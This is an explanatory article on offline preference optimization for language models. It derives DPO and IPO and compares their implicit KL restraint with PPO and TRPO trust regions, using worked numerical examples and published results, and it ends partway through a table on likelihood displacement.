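# Trust-Region Constraints in Offline Preference Optimization

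## Preference training with and without a reward model

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one a judge (a person or another language model) rated higher, and adjust the model to produce more responses of the kind judges favor. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses throughout training and a scoring function grades them. The best-known online method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Offline methods, chiefly direct preference optimization (DPO), train on a fixed set of comparisons without generating new responses. PPO also keeps each update within an approximate trust region, the neighborhood of a model within which an update computed from that model's own samples is reliable. Offline training limits how far the model moves only indirectly, and several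 research groups have tried to give it a better constraint. Both approaches start from the same objective, and the DPO loss can be derived from it in a few lines of algebra.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

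Preference training usually begins from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to predict example responses token by token. The loss covers only the response tokens, not the prompt, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Preference pairs supply information that SFT cannot, namely that one acceptable answer is better than another. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). In the widely used Reddit TL;DR data, for instance, the prompt is a long post and the responses are two candidate summaries.

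The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first turns them into a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x,y). Developers typically start from the SFT model and add a layer that maps its final internal state to a score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

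P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If one response leads by 1, its probability of being preferred is 73 percent, and if it leads by 2, the probability is 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the predicted choices for that prompt. DPO depends on this property.

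### Reward minus a penalty for moving

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x from the training set and responses y generated by the policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model where training began. Developers choose the positive coefficient β, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on text close to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

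The log-ratio of a response, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference and negative if less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms, the log-ratio of A is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and that of B is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages these log-ratios over the trained policy's responses, which gives 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = 0.37. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's responses, is 0.51 for the same two policies.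 The RLHF objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which penalizes a policy most heavily for putting substantial probability where the reference had very little.

Now let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and set β to 0.5. A policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1 and a divergence of log 2 = 0.69, so its objective value is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The reference policy has a value of 0.5. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.88 and has a value of 0.72.

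There are far too many possible responses to list, so the standard RLHF recipe subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled response and uses PPO to maximize the result. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own output, so the method has to keep generating text.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same optimum without generating text during training and without a separate reward model. For a single prompt, the objective is the average over y drawn from π of

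r(x,y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log π(y|x) − log [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)].

The expression inside the last bracket is positive for any response the reference can produce, but summed over all responses it does not come to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

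π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize can be written as KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. In the two-response example, the weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 for A and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5 for B. Their sum Z is 4.19, so A gets probability 3.69/4.19 = 0.88, as before.

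This closed form predates DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use, since computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is β times the margin, where the margin is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one:

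P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(β × margin).

Here the margin still belongs to the unknown optimal policy π*. DPO puts the policy under training in its place and fits it to the recorded choices exactly as one would fit a reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ(β × margin), averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

In the example, the log-ratios of A and B at the optimum are 0.57 and −1.43, so the margin is 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the original reward difference of 1. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the implied reward. Dropping Z(x) loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

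The gradient of the loss pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, with weight β σ(−β × margin) on each pair. The policy starts equal to the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight β/2. The weight then shrinks on pairs the policy orders correctly and grows on pairs it gets wrong.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward function with finite values exists. This equivalence concerns the optima under ideal conditions, and the two procedures approach them differently. The DPO loss contains no average over the policy's current output, and β acts only through the margins of the preference pairs in the dataset.

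### The IPO loss

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin is, and when the labels all favor one response, this can make the KL penalty ineffective. To address this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward with the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one drawn from the policy that generated the data. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the incentive to widen a margin is bounded.

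At the optimum of this new objective, the difference between the log-ratios of any two responses equals 1/β times the difference between their chances of winning. A dataset holds individual choices, though, and no winning chances. The derivation gets around this by letting each pair count twice, once in each order: with the winner first the target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/β, and with the loser first it is 0. The two squared errors combine, up to a constant, into one squared error whose target lies halfway between:

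L_IPO = (margin − 1/(2β))², averaged over the pairs.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) write the loss in this form in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Other papers scale it differently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the coefficient τ and multiply the squared error by it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the margin by β and sets the target at ½. These versions have the same minimum, but their loss values are not comparable.

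With β = 0.5, IPO's target margin is 1, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to the reference. A policy that started evenly split between A and B would stop at 73 percent for A, the preferred response. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 and the factor is about 148. Increasing the margin beyond the target raises the IPO loss but lowers the DPO loss.

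### Who wrote the responses, and when

DPO and IPO are loss functions, and a developer can apply them to fresh responses as well as to a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how fresh the responses are. One copy of the model trains while another generates responses, and the generating copy receives the current weights every s updates. With s = ∞, all the responses come from the starting model, and training is offline. With s = 1, they come from the current model at every step. Training is semi-online at values in between, which were 5, 10 and 100 in the experiments. Iterative DPO, an older practice, is close to offline because it trains on the whole dataset before generating a new set of responses from the resulting model and repeating the process.

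The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no unified definition of "online" and "offline", and notes that some researchers classify even RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed. The least confusing definitions refer only to the responses. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while semi-online training refreshes them every few steps. Online training is any training on responses from models produced during the run, and on-policy training is the strict case in which the current model generates the responses at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues use "online" for the on-policy case, s = 1. Fresh responses also need fresh labels from a reward model, a judge or a program that checks answers, and much of the appeal of offline training is that it doesn't need them.

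The reference policy is the model from which the loss measures movement, while the sampling policy is the model that generated the responses. In the basic recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, they are the same, since the SFT model generates both responses in every pair and then serves as π_ref. When a dataset's source model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, which brings the reference policy closer to the sampling policy but doesn't make them identical.

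Current practice often does little to close this gap. The open language model Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model from another developer, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. These pairs make up a little under half of the DPO data. The developers chose this approach deliberately, arguing in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the value of a pair lies mainly in the difference in quality between its two responses. Lambert contrasts this with the thinking behind Tülu 3, a model from a year earlier, whose developers held that some of the responses should come from the model under training. If the reference model is Olmo's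 own SFT model, as is usual, the loss on the Qwen pairs measures how far Olmo has moved from that model on text that two Qwen models wrote.

Online training updates the policy that generates responses, but it does not always update the reference. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyzes an online procedure in which each round draws responses from the latest policy, yet every update remains relative to the original reference. *Humanline* (2025) describes online training as including a periodic reset of the reference to the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues treat updating the reference as a separate setting, and either hold π_ref fixed or update it along with the generating model. An experiment that changes both the sampling policy and the reference at once cannot show which change produced a gain.

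PPO generates a batch of responses, takes a few update steps on them, and clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the batch, so that moving the ratio past a cap doesn't improve the objective. It then discards the batch and samples again from the updated policy. Both the data and the policy from which PPO measures each change are therefore updated during training. Ordinary offline DPO keeps one reference policy for the whole run and trains on a fixed set of responses, which may have come from a different model. If PPO's safety comes from limiting each update and then resampling, what can replace that process when the data never change?

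## How TRPO and PPO limit each policy update

PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), both use responses sampled from an older policy to estimate how well an updated policy performs, and the estimate gets worse as the two policies diverge.

### Estimating a new policy's reward from old samples

Let π_old be the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. The importance ratio of a response,

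w = π(y|x) / π_old(y|x),

is the factor by which its probability has changed since sampling. Multiplying each reward by its ratio corrects for the change of policy, because the average of w × r over π_old's responses equals the average of r over π's own responses. Suppose π_old gives response A a probability of 0.10 and response B 0.90, and only A earns a reward, of 1. If π raises A to 0.12, its ratio is 1.2 and the reweighted average is 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, exactly the new policy's expected reward.

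If a whole response counts as one action, this correction is exact in expectation however far the policy has moved, provided π_old could have produced every response that π can. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the natural view of RLHF, since the reward model scores only finished responses. The correction still leaves sampling error. Suppose a response has a reward of 1, and π_old produces it once in a thousand samples while π produces it half the time, so its ratio is 500. In batches of 100 responses, about nine in ten won't contain it. In the others, a single copy adds 5 to the average reward, when its true contribution is 0.5. The correction also leaves the reward model's mistakes in place, since the ratio changes how much a response counts but not its score.

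TRPO and PPO were designed for tasks such as robot control, where an agent takes many actions in sequence. In a language model each token becomes an action, and the context (the prompt plus the tokens so far) is the situation in which the model chooses it. The advantage A of a token estimates how much more reward follows from that choice than from the policy's average choice in the same context. With ρ for the importance ratio of a single token, the surrogate objective is

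L(π) = the average, over responses from π_old, of the sum of ρ × A over their tokens.

The surrogate L reweights the choices within each context but still averages over the contexts that π_old produced. A policy that has learned to open its answers differently will often reach contexts that π_old rarely reached, and L doesn't include the effect of this change. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that L and the true expected reward have the same gradient at π = π_old. A small enough step that improves one therefore improves the other, but the gradient alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

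*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-level surrogate as an approximation to the whole-response ratio, which is the product of the token ratios. The approximation replaces that product with 1 plus the sum of each ratio's deviation from 1. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. At 1 percent the values are 2.70 and 2.00, and at 5 percent they are 131.5 and 6. The sum varies much less from sample to sample than the product does, but its bias grows with the length of the response and the size of the update.

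### TRPO's lower bound

Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be. Let J(π) be the policy's expected reward, and add J(π_old) to L as a constant so that the two agree at the starting point. Then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C × max KL(π_old ‖ π), with C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)².

A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The maximum is over all contexts, and the divergence compares the two policies' next-token probabilities in each context. This KL divergence averages over the old policy's choices, while the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the choices of the policy being trained.

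At π = π_old the divergence is zero, so the right-hand side equals the current expected reward. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value therefore has a higher true expected reward than π_old. If the advantages are exact, repeatedly maximizing the right-hand side never lowers the true expected reward.

With γ = 0.99, the constant C is 39,600 times A_max, so updates that respected it would be tiny. In practice, TRPO therefore maximizes L while keeping the average KL over the sampled contexts below a chosen δ. This permits useful steps but gives up the guarantee, which depends on the maximum KL.

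Language-model training usually has no discount, and at γ = 1 the constant is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a replacement for responses of at most T tokens:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ surrogate gain − 2 R_max T(T − 1) D².

R_max is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest total variation distance in any context, which is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The penalty is zero when T = 1, as it should be if a whole response is one action. With T = 1,000 and rewards between −1 and 1, moving 0.1 percent of the probability in a single context raises the penalty to about 2, the whole range of possible rewards. Another of their bounds replaces the worst context with the sum of the shifts along an average response, giving a penalty of 4 R_max times that sum. This bound is tighter for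 long responses. But the surrogate gain can never exceed 2 R_max times the same sum, so the bound limits how much an update can lower the expected reward but can never guarantee an improvement. The theory explains why distance from the sampling policy matters, but practitioners still have to find the step size by experiment.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's constrained step needs second-order calculations that scale badly to large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the constraint and changed the objective instead. For each token, PPO maximizes

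min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. What the objective does to a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on whether its ratio is inside the range. Outside the range, it also matters on which side.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the term | Push on the token's probability |
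|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Inside, 0.8 to 1.2 | ρA | Up |
| Positive | Outside, above 1.2 | 1.2A, constant | None |
| Positive | Outside, below 0.8 | ρA | Up |
| Negative | Inside, 0.8 to 1.2 | ρA | Down |
| Negative | Outside, below 0.8 | 0.8A, constant | None |
| Negative | Outside, above 1.2 | ρA | Down |

With ε = 0.2, a good token with A = 2 and a ratio of 1.5 has an unclipped value of 3 and a clipped value of 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 for every ratio above 1.2, so the gradient there is zero. If the same token's ratio has fallen to 0.5, perhaps because updates on other tokens lowered it, the unclipped value is 1 and the clipped value is 1.6. The minimum is then the unclipped value, and the gradient still pushes the token up. Without the minimum, a good token that had lost half its probability would get no gradient to bring it back. For a bad token with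 A = −2, the cases are reversed. At a ratio of 0.5 the values are −1 and −1.6, and the gradient is zero. At 1.5 they are −3 and −2.4, and the gradient still pushes the token down. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines these cases into one condition, under which a token contributes a gradient if A(ρ − 1) ≤ 0 or |ρ − 1| ≤ ε.

Where the clipped objective is flat, it gives no incentive to move the ratio further, but it also doesn't push the ratio back into the range. One large gradient step can therefore move a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5 without any later correction from the clipped term. Since all tokens share the network's parameters, updates on other tokens can move it even further. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy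 Optimization* (2024) notes that a policy can step arbitrarily far past the point where the gradient vanishes.

Enforcing the trust region exactly takes little extra computation, at least in simulated robotics. Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, added a repair phase after each round of updates. This phase checks every sampled state and takes further gradient steps on a KL penalty until no state exceeds the limit. On a walking task, it took 5 to 10 gradient steps on top of the usual 160. Removing the repair phase raised average reward on most tasks, but some runs went badly.

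The clip also has no effect on the first update of a batch if PPO measures ratios from the weights it had when the batch began. Every ratio is then 1 (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Clipping can matter only if PPO makes further updates on the same batch.

### A limit on each step, with two anchors

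Response A, treated here as a single action, has a probability of 0.10 under π_old. With ε = 0.2, its term in the objective stops growing when its probability reaches 0.12. After resampling, the updated policy becomes the new π_old, so the cap for the second round is 0.12 × 1.2 = 0.144. If every round uses its full allowance, ten rounds raise A's probability to 0.10 × 1.2¹⁰ = 0.62. The clip therefore limits each step but not the total distance. Resampling also updates the advantage estimates between steps. A's reward of 1 initially exceeds the policy's average of 0.10 by 0.90, but once A's probability reaches 0.62, its advantage has fallen to 0.38.

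In practice, PPO clips each token's probability ratio separately, which is looser than clipping the ratio for the whole response. If all 20 tokens in a response reach a ratio of 1.2, the response becomes about 38 times as likely in one round.

In RLHF, the KL penalty from the original objective limits the total distance. Ahmadian and colleagues state explicitly that π_old in the clip is not π_ref in the penalty. The clip measures change from the policy that wrote the latest batch, which changes every round, while the penalty measures it from the initial model, which normally stays fixed. If A starts at 0.10 in the SFT model and β is 0.5, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives A a probability of 0.45. A's probability would reach about 0.43 in the eighth round and stop rising in the ninth. With β = 0.1, the optimal probability is above 0.99, and the penalty would hardly limit the increase.

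The two anchors are easy to confuse because KL penalties can serve either purpose. The 2017 PPO paper also tested a version that replaces clipping with a penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π), which limits the step. After each round, the algorithm halves the penalty coefficient if the measured divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a strong enough penalty for moving away from the latest policy, reset to the new policy every round, can keep good responses within reach without any clipping.

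RLHF instead subtracts from the reward a penalty for diverging from the initial model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains why this is convenient. The current policy generates the responses, so averaging their log-ratios estimates KL(π ‖ π_ref) without summing over the whole vocabulary at each token. Sampling from the current policy is also why this divergence runs in the opposite direction from TRPO's.

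### How much clipping matters in language-model training

The step limit was essential in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a clip or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty toward π_old averaged 0.74.

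Ahmadian and colleagues found almost none of this benefit in RLHF. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries and dialogues, and the clip was active less than 5 percent of the time on average. Turning it off improved results slightly, if anything. They attribute this to fine-tuned language models concentrating their probability on a few tokens and changing slowly from one batch to the next, which makes large, destructive updates rare. A plain policy gradient also had a higher win rate than PPO, as judged by GPT-4, with 70.4 versus 67.6 percent on summaries and 52.3 versus 32.0 percent on dialogues with Llama-7B. But it also estimated advantages differently, so the difference can't be attributed to removing the clip alone. All of these runs kept the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

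More recent training makes it harder for the clip to limit policy change, because developers often take several updates on each batch to save generation time. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but computes a response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) varied how often each batch was reused when training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems. Despite the clip, GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Splitting fresh batches into as many as eight smaller updates did not by itself cause collapse.

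Their alternative, CFPO, replaces the clipped term with

ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)².

For a positive advantage, CFPO's term peaks at ρ = 1 + ε, where PPO's term goes flat, and then declines. With A = 1, ε = 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5, PPO's slope is 0 and CFPO's is −1.5, so CFPO's gradient pulls the ratio back toward 1.2. When each batch gets only one update, the two objectives are equivalent. With more reuse, CFPO stayed stable for longer and matched GRPO on most of the reasoning tests, although it scored lower on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K at two of three model sizes. At 16 passes, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with CFPO broke down.

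Çağatan and colleagues also made the same substitution in ordinary RLHF with Llama3-8B, leaving all other settings at their defaults. The clipped baseline was RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Measure | SFT model | Clipped (RLOO) | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length, % | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
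| IFEval (following exact instructions), % | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

The clipped run's responses grew longer as its reward rose, which explains why correcting for length lowers its score so much. Removing the penalty for moving away from the SFT model lowered the clipped model's benchmark average further, to 0.505, but CFPO's only to 0.572. These results are good evidence that the shape of the step limit affects the final model. The evidence that pulling ratios back helped is weaker, because CFPO also raised the reward more slowly, and a policy that changes less tends to keep more of its old abilities.

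Two other experiments interfere with the clip more precisely. In *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba multiplied each token's ratio by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. When the noise could change which tokens the clip excluded, training collapsed. When it changed only the size of the gradient, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, rose from a baseline of 37 percent to about 40. Further tests traced the gain to tokens just beyond the boundary, whose gradients the ordinary clip discards. It therefore matters a great deal which tokens are excluded, and the standard rule is a rather crude way to choose them.

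Qi and colleagues argue that clipping is crude because the ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, which exceeds the cap, even though its probability has risen by only about 0.01. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the limit. In their experiments, removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning faster. Their method excludes tokens based on how much probability has moved, and it also gained reward faster than GRPO in two RLHF runs with a learned reward model.

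The stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100 percent accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5 percent of updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a bad response. Blocking only these updates was enough to stabilize training.

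Part of the danger in that test came from software. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, and without a trust region this discrepancy grew during training. Qi and colleagues' own method had been stable, but training collapsed when they changed only its anchor, from the probabilities recorded at generation to probabilities recomputed by the training program. A trust region has to be anchored to the policy that wrote the samples, and here even a numerical difference between two copies of one model was enough to make it fail. In offline training the difference can be far larger, as when Olmo 3 was trained on pairs written by Qwen.

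## What DPO's KL term restrains on a fixed dataset

DPO's β does not ensure that the trained policy stays near the reference policy. DPO takes both β and the reference policy from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss uses β only through the margins of the pairs in the dataset. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over the policy's own responses, which offline training never samples.

### Equal loss, unequal divergence

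Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The dataset contains one comparison, between a preferred and a rejected response, and the third response never appears in it.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Margin | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Second trained policy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 1.23 |

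Both trained policies make the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss for any β. The first has moved probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, as a developer would want. The second assigns 92 percent probability to the unseen response, which appears in none of the comparisons.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor never changes the DPO loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) expresses this problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. Its solutions form a line, and at one end both probabilities are close to zero.

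Part of the penalty does survive in the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, separate the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that doesn't. For a single recorded choice, with Δ = β × margin, this gives

−log σ(Δ) = −Δ/2 + log cosh(Δ/2) + log 2.

The first term falls as the margin widens. The second is zero when the margin is zero and grows in both directions, so it restrains the margin. If the second term covered every pair of responses the policy could produce, it would be zero only when π equals π_ref. Guo and colleagues prove that any optimum would then give all unseen responses the same log-ratio. On the labeled pairs alone, the term restrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. In the example, the policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) incurs no penalty because the preferred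 and rejected responses are still equally likely.

For small margins, log cosh(Δ/2) is close to Δ²/8, so the restraint is roughly a penalty on the squared margin. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) compares this penalty with the real KL penalty. When both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared margin is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), because the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, whose probabilities must sum to 1. When the responses come from the reference, that average is no longer zero once the policies differ, which adds an extra term to the squared margin's gradient. During training, this term lowers the probability of typical reference responses, both preferred and rejected, and it gets stronger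 as the policy moves away from the reference. In a four-response example, the two gradients agreed closely at large β. At small β, their cosine similarity dropped and could turn negative, in which case a gradient step that reduces the squared margin increases the KL divergence.

A lower DPO loss also does not guarantee better answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs one policy that gives the best of three responses a probability of 0.60, the second-best 0.07 and the worst 0.33, and another that gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first policy has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but the second wins more often against the original model and is slightly closer to it.

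### Margins without an upper limit

In the split above, the term that favors a wider margin has a constant slope of −1/2 in Δ. The restraining term has a slope of ½ tanh(Δ/2), which approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. So if one response always wins, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin, however large β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the formula for the optimal policy. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a win probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. That difference remains infinite when divided by β, so the losing response gets a probability of zero for every β. If judges chose the better response only 80 percent of the time, the optimal margin would be finite, at ln 4/β, or about 14 when β is 0.1. But in a dataset that records one choice per pair, every winner has won 100 percent of its comparisons. Even if three judges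 labeled each pair independently, all three would pick the better response about half the time.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tested DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to giving the top response all the probability at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

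In ordinary training, β still affects how far the policy moves. The loss gives the recorded winner a 99 percent probability once Δ reaches 4.6, which takes a margin of 46 with β = 0.1 and only 9.2 with β = 0.5. The gradient is very small beyond that point, so a larger β makes it fade at a smaller margin, though it never reaches zero.

RLHF has the same infinite optimum when it fits a reward model to one-sided data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the consequences in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this somewhat accidental protection.

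When the margin is very wide, most of it has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. In the three-response example, the preferred response's log-ratio can't rise above ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, because its probability can't exceed 1, but the rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise finds that the logarithm gives the rejected response a disproportionate effect on the loss.

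IPO's finite target removes this incentive, but it does not constrain the unseen response's probability. With β = 0.455, the target 1/(2β) is ln 3. Both trained policies in the table match it exactly, so both have the lowest possible IPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, with infinitely many optimal policies. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data-generating policy and the reference can produce exactly the same responses, and it averages over all of those responses, whereas a finite dataset covers only a few.

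Both losses also change the policy on prompts where the reference is already good. The margin is zero whenever the policy equals the reference, and for almost any set of recorded choices, moving it away from zero lowers both losses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves under fairly mild assumptions that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is already optimal.

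### Falling probabilities of preferred responses

The network and the optimizer determine what happens to the unseen response if the loss doesn't. Suppose each of the three responses had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient descent would raise the preferred score, lower the rejected one by the same amount, and leave the unseen one unchanged. At a margin of ln 3, the policy would be (0.62, 0.21, 0.18), close to the first policy in the table. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that DPO has no preference signal for a response missing from the data and doesn't update it.

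A language model uses the same parameters for all responses rather than storing a separate score for each. Several research groups have found that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Others had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts.

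| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
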